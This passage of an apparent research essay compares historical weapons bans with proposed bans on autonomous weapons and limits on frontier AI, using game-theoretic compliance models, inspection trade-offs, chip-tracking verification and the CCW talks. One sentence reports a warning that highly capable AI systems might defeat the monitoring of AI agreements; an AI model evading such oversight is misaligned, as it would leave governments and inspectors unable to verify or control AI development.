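- it causes needless injury by current medical standards
- it is inherently indiscriminate, so its users cannot aim it at military targets or control its effects
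- it is notorious enough to provoke public campaigns
- enough states are committed to regulating it
- the ban is clear and narrow
- others can identify violations

Crootof's merged list includes novelty only as an obstacle to a ban, which simplifies what Watts found. He thought the record was mixed, and noted that soldiers tend to suppress weapons with no recognisable predecessor. That would make such weapons easier to ban.

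*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reduced the earlier lists to two factors, desirability and feasibility. Control of a weapon is desirable to states when its "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can follow it, states can check one another's compliance, and few states have to agree.

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. For each one, they examined how campaigners described the problem, whom they mobilised and lobbied, and which diplomatic forum they chose.

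### Useful weapons survive

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter more than anything else in whether a ban succeeds, and Scharre and Lamberth agree. Watts adds that states are especially reluctant to give up weapons that can reach otherwise inaccessible enemies. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons, for example, can kill soldiers inside fortifications. Despite long campaigns against them, the CCW only restricts their use near civilians, so armies may still use them against enemy soldiers. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft were improving, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. An autonomous drone that can keep attacking after jamming cuts its radio link offers the same kind of access.

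States will sometimes give up a useful weapon, as most have done with chemical weapons. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to breathe, see and aim. Scharre and Lamberth think most states avoid gas anyway because they consider the suffering excessive and fear that the enemy would use it too. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that own them have no substitute for them.

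Scharre and Lamberth judge that the legal status of an agreement has made little difference to whether a ban succeeds. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet, although no treaty required this, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing German soldiers who carried one. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

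### Clear lines

Simple, complete prohibitions have mostly lasted better than rules that permit a weapon against some targets and forbid it against others. Early twentieth-century rules allowed submarines and bombers but limited what they could attack. Those limits proved impractical in war, and states soon ignored them. The CCW's draft text on autonomous weapons is closer to the submarine rules than to a complete prohibition like the ban on gas, because it would allow any autonomous weapon that an army can use lawfully.

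A ban on all military AI would be too broad to work. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to an agreement by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise, under which diplomats would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops. But states did ban particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states might likewise restrict specific military uses of AI.

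They advise that a ban on a new technology refer to a weapon's purpose, because technical details change. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with gas, and Germany later released gas from canisters instead. Protocol IV follows this advice, but the CCW experts define autonomous weapons by their capability.

Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is difficult to ban because it is a function almost any weapon could have, not a category of weapon. The same system may select its own targets on one mission and have a human select them on the next. Autonomy causes no characteristic wound, and campaigners have no photographs of victims like those that helped turn the public against landmines. Rosert and Sauer suggest requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a list of machines. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer accepts that the two might be "two sides of the same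 coin" but considers them different approaches. Requiring human control would avoid some disputes about definitions, but it wouldn't make violations easier to detect.

### Four bans compared

The table rates six of these factors for the three existing bans when states agreed to them, and for a broad ban on autonomous weapons now. "Helps" means the factor makes a ban easier to get or keep.

| Factor | Test ban (1963) | Orbital ban (1967) | Laser ban (1995) | Autonomous weapons ban |
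|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Hinders |
| Substitutes | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed |
| Clarity of the line | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders |
| Visibility of violations | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders |
| Prior deployment | Hinders | Helps | Helps | Hinders |
| Number of states needed | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Hinders |

Open-air nuclear tests were still useful in 1963, but American strategy depended on them less than before. Bombs in orbit had less military value than missiles, and armies had little need for blinding lasers. But armies value autonomous weapons highly because they can keep fighting when their communications are jammed and react faster than people.

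Governments had substitutes for what they banned. They could test bombs underground, put warheads on missiles instead of in orbit, and dazzle or shoot soldiers instead of blinding them. A remotely piloted drone, however, can replace an autonomous one only while its radio link works, and no human gunner can replace the automatic guns that protect ships from fast missiles.

Bans differ in how clearly they define what they prohibit. A ban on nuclear explosions is clear because an explosion either happens or doesn't. In the space ban, "nuclear weapon" is equally clear, but "place in orbit" left room for the Soviet system that flew only part of an orbit. Crootof considers the laser ban clear, but the delegates disagreed about what "specifically designed" meant. Governments still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

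**Visibility.** Most of the explosions banned in 1963 were easy to detect. A single warhead in orbit would have been harder to detect, though a large number would have been hard to hide. Widespread blinding would be obvious, but it would be hard to tell whether a particular laser was meant to blind. When an autonomous weapon attacks, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a human approved it. Crootof points to conflicting reports about how autonomous South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot is.

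**Prior deployment.** States banned orbital bombs and blinding lasers before either was in regular service, but open-air nuclear testing was well established when they banned it in 1963. Many navies already rely on automatic defensive guns, and some armies have missiles that find their own targets.

**Number of states.** Three governments could make the test ban mostly work, though France and China kept testing. Only two could have put large numbers of nuclear bombs in orbit. Militaries in roughly thirty countries were interested in lasers, according to Rosert and Sauer, but only a few were close to having a weapon designed to blind. Dozens of states and many companies could build autonomous weapons from cheap parts and software.

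The availability of substitutes is the only one of the six factors that helped all three existing bans. Prior deployment evidently doesn't prevent a ban, because the test ban ended a routine practice. The ratings can't be added up, since nobody knows how much weight each factor deserves.

A narrower ban would do better. If states banned only autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants, navies could keep their anti-missile guns, and soldiers or remote pilots could often take the place of the banned weapons. The line between banned and permitted weapons would also be clearer, but violations would be just as hard to detect.

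### Developers among the causes

Crootof's twelve factors do not include consensus among developers. Public campaigning comes closest, and she says the coalition against autonomous weapons includes scientists and Nobel laureates as well as lawyers, philosophers and human rights activists. She considers such pressure "far from decisive", because decades of campaigning had not produced a ban on nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons adopted one in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

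Watts does give weight to one profession's opinion, the military's. Officers often attended the conferences that wrote the laws of war in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the other delegates tended to defer to them about weapons. The laser ban fits this pattern, since the Pentagon changed its position when hardly anyone in the military would defend the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth don't list scientists as a cause either, but they mention that a weapon already in service may have advocates inside the bureaucracy.

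Rosert and Sauer come closest to treating experts as a cause. In their framework, experts can start a campaign and change officials' beliefs by giving them scientific information. Academics were the first to object to autonomous weapons, and in 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. But the issue gained political momentum only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012 and 2013. On this account, a few well-informed experts can put a weapon on the agenda even if most of its developers disagree with them.

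None of these studies measured developer consensus, so they do not prove that it has no effect. To measure it, a researcher would need to know what the makers of each weapon thought of a ban, and for most weapons nobody recorded that.

### The dispute over the laser precedent

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic told CCW delegates that Protocol IV was a model for banning "fully autonomous weapons". They argued that people had raised five similar concerns about the two weapons:

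- **Conscience.** The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. In 1995 the European Parliament condemned deliberate blinding in these terms. Many people are similarly disturbed by the thought of machines deciding whom to kill.
- **Civilians.** Delegates feared that lasers would blind civilians as well as soldiers. Autonomous weapons might fail to tell the two apart.
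- **Spread.** The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and could reach terrorists. The 2015 letter predicted much the same for autonomous weapons.
- **Unclear law.** India and Sweden believed that existing law already forbade blinding, but Sweden still wanted an explicit rule to remove other states' doubts.
- **Legitimate technology.** Governments feared that a ban would hold back useful lasers, but Protocol IV did not. Human Rights Watch expected the same for civilian robots.

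Human Rights Watch admitted that blinding lasers are one type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform it. It argued that this difference makes an early ban "even more pressing", since autonomous weapons could set off an arms race and harm far more people.

Crootof replied the same month that only one of her twelve factors, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She considers some of the others irrelevant or inconclusive. A bullet fired by a robot, for example, causes the same wound as one fired by a person. Others count against a ban, because in her view autonomous weapons are uniquely effective, already in use and hard to define, and their users can easily conceal violations. She thinks they have more in common with submarines and crossbows than with blinding lasers. Her main criticism is that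 Human Rights Watch acknowledged how revolutionary the weapons could be without asking whether this would make states less willing to give them up.

Some of Crootof's judgements are open to challenge. She says there is no history of related regulation, yet landmines also kill without a human decision to fire, and the CCW has restricted them since 1980. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws on the 1996 landmine rules to argue for regulation rather than a ban. Crootof counts some missiles that find their own targets after launch as autonomous weapons already in use, whereas Human Rights Watch was writing about machines that did not yet exist. Armies would have to give up less under a treaty that exempted the older systems.

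The two sides are also answering different questions. Human Rights Watch mainly explains why states *should* ban the weapons, and Crootof predicts whether they *will*. Suppose a campaign has a probability *p* of producing a ban that prevents harm *H*, at a cost *C*. It is worth attempting if

*pH* > *C*

If the harm is a hundred times greater, the campaign is worth the same effort even with a hundredth of the chance of success. The greater stakes are therefore a good reason to try, but they do not make success more likely. They may make it less likely, because the abilities that make autonomous weapons dangerous also make armies want them. Campaigning for a ban also means giving up the chance to agree on something less ambitious. Crootof prefers regulation, and notes that states have accepted rules on nuclear weapons while refusing to ban them.

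A report on the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep their lead in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The same reasoning could help a ban on cheap autonomous drones succeed, provided the leading armies trusted their rivals to comply.

Timing a ban is difficult. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called an outright prohibition of these weapons premature because nobody yet knew whether they would harm civilians more or less than existing ones. He also thought it would fail because most major military powers were already determined to have them. Scharre and Lamberth describe the same problem. Armies have less to lose from a ban before they adopt a weapon, but they don't yet know what they would be giving up. By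 the time they know, they may depend on it. The ban on blinding lasers largely avoided this problem because doctors could describe the effects of blindness without waiting for a war.

### Chemists, biologists and the Soviet programme

The 2015 letter also claims that chemists and biologists broadly supported agreements that successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons, but chemists have not always done so. The German chemist Fritz Haber organised the first large gas attack of the First World War. The American Chemical Society campaigned against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. By the time of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemists and chemical companies supported a ban.

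The 1993 convention bans making, owning and transferring chemical weapons, and it created an organisation that can carry out inspections. The Hoover Institution credits these inspections and a strong taboo for making the ban effective. Syria's government still used poison gas against its own people after joining the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had urged the country's leaders to apply the new methods of genetics to weapons. Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, did part of the work, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military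 site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The letter's claim that most biologists supported the ban may still be true, since the Soviet staff were a small part of the world's profession. But the Soviet Union needed only enough biologists to staff its weapons program, and it could recruit them in secret and tell them that the Americans were doing the same. The opinion of scientists who could speak freely had little influence on them. Surveys of AI researchers likewise reach few of those working in military laboratories in China and Russia.

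Dissent by a single developer eventually helped to expose the violation, although the profession's support for the treaty had not prevented it. In 1989, when the convention had been in force for 14 years, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme.

"Successfully prohibited" is therefore too strong a description of biological weapons, at least when it comes to production. No state is known to have used them in a major war since 1972, but their limited military value may explain that as much as the ban does. The United States gave up its own programme after concluding that the weapons were of little use.

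### Few cases and known outcomes

The researchers define success differently. Crootof requires a ban that states have enacted and that limits the weapon's use. Scharre and Lamberth count any restraint on developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon, even without a treaty. Rosert and Sauer try to explain the adoption of a binding rule. By Crootof's standard, a ban can still count as a success despite the Soviet programme, but by Scharre and Lamberth's the programme was a huge violation. Crootof lists nuclear weapons among the failures, whereas Scharre and Lamberth include the Outer Space Treaty among the successes. These judgements are compatible, because states have kept their nuclear weapons while agreeing not to station them in orbit.

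Whether a ban is considered a success can also change over time. Rosert and Sauer described the 1997 landmine treaty as one of the most effective in arms control. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it.

A more serious problem is that the researchers knew which bans had succeeded before they chose their factors. If an irrelevant trait were present or absent at random in each of Crootof's nine classes of weapon, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. One matches the record of success and failure exactly, and nine match it with a single exception. Another ten fit equally well in reverse, with the trait appearing to prevent success. The chance of an apparently good fit is therefore 20/512, or about 4 per cent. Someone who considered 50 such traits would expect about two to look convincing. Crootof's traits are much more plausible than random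 ones, but nine cases are too few to show which of them matter.

The cases are also not all independent evidence, because campaigners against cluster munitions built on the success of the landmine ban. A campaign can partly shape how people judge a weapon's military value. Opponents of landmines publicised studies which found that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. A researcher who later lists low military value as a cause of the ban may be listing a result of the campaign.

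Rosert and Sauer studied two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, so they had no failed campaign for comparison. They acknowledge that their method cannot rank the factors behind success. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that a new rule starts to spread rapidly once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. A third is roughly 64 countries, but only 30 supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020. Campaigners now count well over a third of states as at least open to a binding treaty, but opposition from military powers still prevents negotiations, so which states agree evidently matters more than how many do.

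Predictions are better evidence than explanations made afterwards, because hindsight cannot shape them. Crootof wrote in 2015 that states were unlikely to agree on a successful ban on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his own factors and also thought a ban unlikely in the immediate future, mainly because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain. Both have been right so far, but their forecast was fairly safe, since any one of the military powers could block a treaty.

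## Models of why bans hold, and what they imply for AI

Historical comparisons suggest that a ban lasts longer when states have little use for the weapon and can easily see one another's violations. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on others' choices, explains why both conditions matter and how one can make up for the other. The model also helps to work out what agreement among a weapon's developers could change.

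### When two rivals keep a ban

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon. In each period, such as a year, each state either keeps the agreement or secretly arms. A state does best if it alone has the weapon and worst if only its rival does. It would rather neither had the weapon than both. Let *T* be its benefit in a period when it alone arms, *R* when both keep the agreement and *P* when both arm, so that *T* > *R* > *P*. If the states made this choice only once, each would arm, whatever it expected the other to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

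Repeating the choice gives each state something to lose. Suppose that a cheat receives *T* for *k* periods before its rival finds out, and that both then arm for good, which leaves the cheat with *P*. Governments usually value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, so the model multiplies the benefit by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. Keeping the ban for ever is worth

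*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*)

Cheating is worth *T* for the first *k* periods and *P* after that, which adds up to

[(1 − *d*ᵏ)*T* + *d*ᵏ*P*] / (1 − *d*)

The state keeps the ban if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival notices after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, *d* must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, which is about 0.84. Governments must therefore be more patient when detection is slower. Two governments with a *d* of 0.9 could keep this ban if detection took up to six periods, but not seven.

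The value of the weapon matters just as much. The same two governments could tolerate a detection delay of 22 periods if cheating were worth 3.2 instead of 5, but only one period if it were worth 20. Armies had good substitutes for orbital bombs and blinding lasers, which may be why the bans on both lasted without inspectors. Open-air nuclear tests were more useful, but rivals could detect them within days.

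The model has important limits. It shows that a ban can last but not that states will agree on one, because mutual arming is also stable. A state that expects its rival to arm gains nothing by holding back. The model also assumes that the rival can still respond after discovering a violation. If a head start let the cheat win permanently, the rival could never punish it, and patience would not protect the ban. Finally, the model includes only two states. If 30 states each had an independent 98 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all would comply would be only 55 per cent.

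### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

States could shorten *k* by letting their rivals inspect everything, but they almost never do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that this is because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each period an attempt to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which rises as the first state opens itself to inspection. The first state has no reason to cheat if

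*d*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *dλG* − *c*

where *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *c* is the cost of trying. Take *d* = 0.9, *S* = 2, *G* = 6 and *c* = 0.5. If an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 46 per cent. If success becomes only a little likelier, at 40 per cent, the required chance of detection jumps to 87 per cent.

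The deal therefore needs a minimum level of openness, but it also has a maximum. The more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and if it learns enough, it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

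Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid the programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

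Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without using inspectors, because a ship takes years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed the weakness of its forces, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Careful design can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The treaty of 1987 relied on narrower checks. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the banned SS-20 missile looked just like the permitted SS-25 from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads without revealing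 the missile's design.

Nobody can measure the trade-off directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer it from what officials wrote at the time. Those officials may have cited secrecy when they disliked a deal for other reasons. But the theory also fits a case outside their study. In 1963 the United States decided not to demand inspection of satellites because it had spy satellites to hide.

### Dual-use technology

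Nearly every military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses. These technologies differ in how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and in how widely armies and businesses rely on them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and closer inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. Nuclear plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but they are few and isolated, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. Warships use technology found in every port, but a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship.

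A weapon can also become easier to distinguish from other uses of the same technology. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. The two governments then agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections.

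The table applies these ideas to two older bans and two possible ones.

| Banned activity | How soon rivals might notice | Distinguishing it from permitted activity | What close inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the atmosphere | Within days | Easy | Little, since sensors work from abroad |
| Nuclear weapon on a satellite | Perhaps never without a close check | Hard | Spy satellites and commercial designs |
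| Software that lets a drone attack without approval | Perhaps only after an attack, if then | Very hard | The code and tactics of the whole drone fleet |
| AI training run on thousands of chips | Perhaps within months, if states track the chips | Hard, since the same chips do other work | AI models, training data and customers' data |

Autonomy software does badly on every count. An army could pass an inspection with drones that wait for a human's approval, then install different software the next day. This makes *k* long, and the software's value in war makes *T* high. If states instead required human control over attacks, as Rosert and Sauer suggest, they would not need to inspect each other's code in peacetime, but they could respond only after an attack.

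Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need big buildings, a lot of electricity and specialised chips. But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it is computing, and its owner has good reasons to keep that secret.

### What developers could change

Neither model includes the people who build the weapon, but their opposition could change the quantities in the models in at least four ways.

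**Withholding labour.** A government cannot build a weapon if nobody will work on it, but it rarely needs many people. Suppose that 100,000 people are qualified and 90 per cent of them refuse. That leaves 10,000, ten times as many as a project with 1,000 jobs needs. If a project needs *n* of *N* qualified people, a boycott can stop it only if the share who refuse is greater than

1 − *n* / *N*

which here is 99 per cent. The figure of 100,000 is realistic for AI, judging by the mailing list for the 2024 survey.

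The same boycott would work if the skills were rarer. With only 5,000 qualified people, a 90 per cent refusal would leave 500, half the number needed. A boycott may also slow a project or make it more expensive if the best people refuse. But a boycott in only one country may weaken that country and make cheating more attractive to its rival.

Developers who accept the job can sometimes do more than those who refuse, by exposing a secret programme. If each of 1,000 employees had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But in practice, governments choose loyal staff, watch them and tell most of them about only part of the project. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

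**Informing governments.** Officials act on what they believe about a weapon's value and about how soon they would detect cheating. Experts can change both beliefs, as scientists did before 1972 when they told Congress that missile defences were easy to overwhelm. Experts need access to officials and a good argument, but not the support of most of their profession. Opponents of a ban can use the same access, as Edward Teller did.

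**Linking experts across rival states.** Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of how a problem works and what would help solve it. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in 1992. He argued that a small group of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, brought it into Kennedy's government, and passed it to Soviet colleagues through meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. When the two governments negotiated the ABM Treaty, some people on both sides already understood why missile defences might lead to more missiles.

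Such a network can help governments reach the better of the two stable outcomes in the basic model, which requires each side to believe that the other wants restraint and understands what would count as cheating. But scientists who share expertise can still side with their own governments, as every scientist did in the 1959 dispute over detecting underground tests. AI experts from rival states would also have to be careful about what they tell each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's study of cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close cooperation and a lot of trust because it risked exposing sensitive information.

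**Lending legitimacy.** Public opposition from a weapon's makers may add to its stigma, making officers and officials less willing to go along with a secret programme. If this reduced the value of cheating from 5 to 4 in the basic model, governments with a *d* of 0.9 could tolerate a detection delay of ten periods instead of six. The effect is probably smallest in dictatorships that can punish dissent.

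Of these four mechanisms, only the boycott requires nearly everyone to agree, so the 2015 letter's claim about "most" physicists matters less than it seems to.

### The record of nuclear inspectors

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have checked compliance with three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and American-Russian limits, and test bans. In each, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. For example, the sensor network built for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The treaty's organisation had a verification budget of roughly $100 million in 2020.

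Weaker inspection systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any hidden plants. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of its declared sites, and other countries discovered it only after defeating Iraq in 1991. The IAEA then drew up agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors investigate suspicious places beyond the declared sites.

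The good record of the stronger systems is limited evidence that they work, because few states are known to have tried to cheat them and successful cheating might still be secret. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while an Additional Protocol applied to it. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear activity there but could not establish the details.

Baker concluded that checking large AI training runs need not be harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already carried out, provided engineers first develop ways to check chips without revealing the owner's data. He also advised states to start with a modest system they could expand. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers let inspectors count intermediate-range missiles before they allowed it for long-range ones.

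### Counting chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what such a system would have to do. Inspectors would need to confirm that the declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is hiding others. Six largely separate methods could contribute:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
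- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could begin using the last three methods fairly soon, but these depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three technical methods reveal more, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers solve several open problems. For instance, nobody can reliably prove from the traffic between chips that the chips ran only the declared program.

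*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because inspectors may not be able to find a secret data centre once it is built. It also warns that highly capable AI systems might defeat the monitoring.

This approach would do little to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Limits on frontier AI would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, but harder to agree on, because governments and companies would have to give up far more.

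Fujimoto and Benz point out that the comparison with missiles is imperfect even for frontier AI. Experts on both sides can check a neutron count because it is a physical measurement, but they don't yet have a comparable way to determine whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that a training run stayed under a size limit without knowing whether the resulting model was safe.

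### A pause that becomes harder to enforce

Some researchers have proposed that the United States and China pause frontier AI development together. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Gan (2026) used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Agreements Have a Clock* to study how long a pause could last.

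In this model, one country is six months behind when both stop. If it secretly continues, it needs *w* months to catch up with its paused rival. Inspectors who would discover such a programme at an average rate of *m* times a month have a chance of 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ of finding it in time. In the notation of the basic model, they deter cheating if

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *P*) / (*R* − *P*)] / *w*

Gan's example uses *T* = 3.2, *R* = 2.5 and *P* = 1.0. At the start *w* is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheat has much more to lose than to gain, but if a government miscalculated and cheated anyway, its secret programme would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

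The difficulty grows because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. The time it needs falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Shorter warning requires more intensive inspection, and at some point the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to the two countries. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, far short of the five years in Plan A. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

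These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, since no evidence supports the particular values given to survival and control, as Gan acknowledges. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, although in the same simulation the leading country still reaches the final level of AI first after its pause ends. On the other hand, Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring. Including the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn valuable secrets, would make agreement harder.

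*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that an agreement could be stable if both blocs believe an uncontrolled race might end in catastrophe for both. The danger is that one bloc suddenly breaks the agreement and gains a decisive advantage before the other can react. With monitoring in almost real time, though, a bloc that cheated might have only hours to gain that advantage.

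### How a limit would end

Weapons bans are usually meant to be permanent, but most proposals to limit frontier AI are not. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

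Finke considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. It would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could still improve their data and methods. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. Those conditions would be hard to write. A list of solved technical problems is easy to check but may not show that AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge the danger more fully but might disagree with the governments it advises.

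States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so the members would have some time to react if an outsider began building one. He assumes that the members could not shut down one another's computers, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a state's reputation. The legitimacy of the limit, and hence the opinion of AI researchers, therefore matters more than it would under a treaty with strong enforcement.

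### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of copying nuclear treaties. Hatz left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons, so the review is more informative about frontier AI than about autonomous weapons.

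In the late 1930s, before nuclear weapons existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, judged that he had limited or ambiguous success.

Another concerns fairness. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers develop a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

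## The AI weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

Governments first discussed a ban on blinding lasers under the CCW in August 1994 and adopted one fourteen months later. They have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention and consensus rule since 2014, but in November 2026 the parties still could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. These talks are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the laser precedent applies to AI weapons.

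### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties told their chair to call an informal meeting of experts on AI weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The AI researchers' open letter came out between the second and third meetings. In December 2016 the parties set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may join.

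By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. These include that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not legally binding, and an army could accept all eleven without giving up any weapons. But they did settle whether existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and governments that oppose a treaty now argue that this law is enough.

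Supporters of a ban had high hopes for the review conference of December 2021. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed a ban. The conference only told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022).

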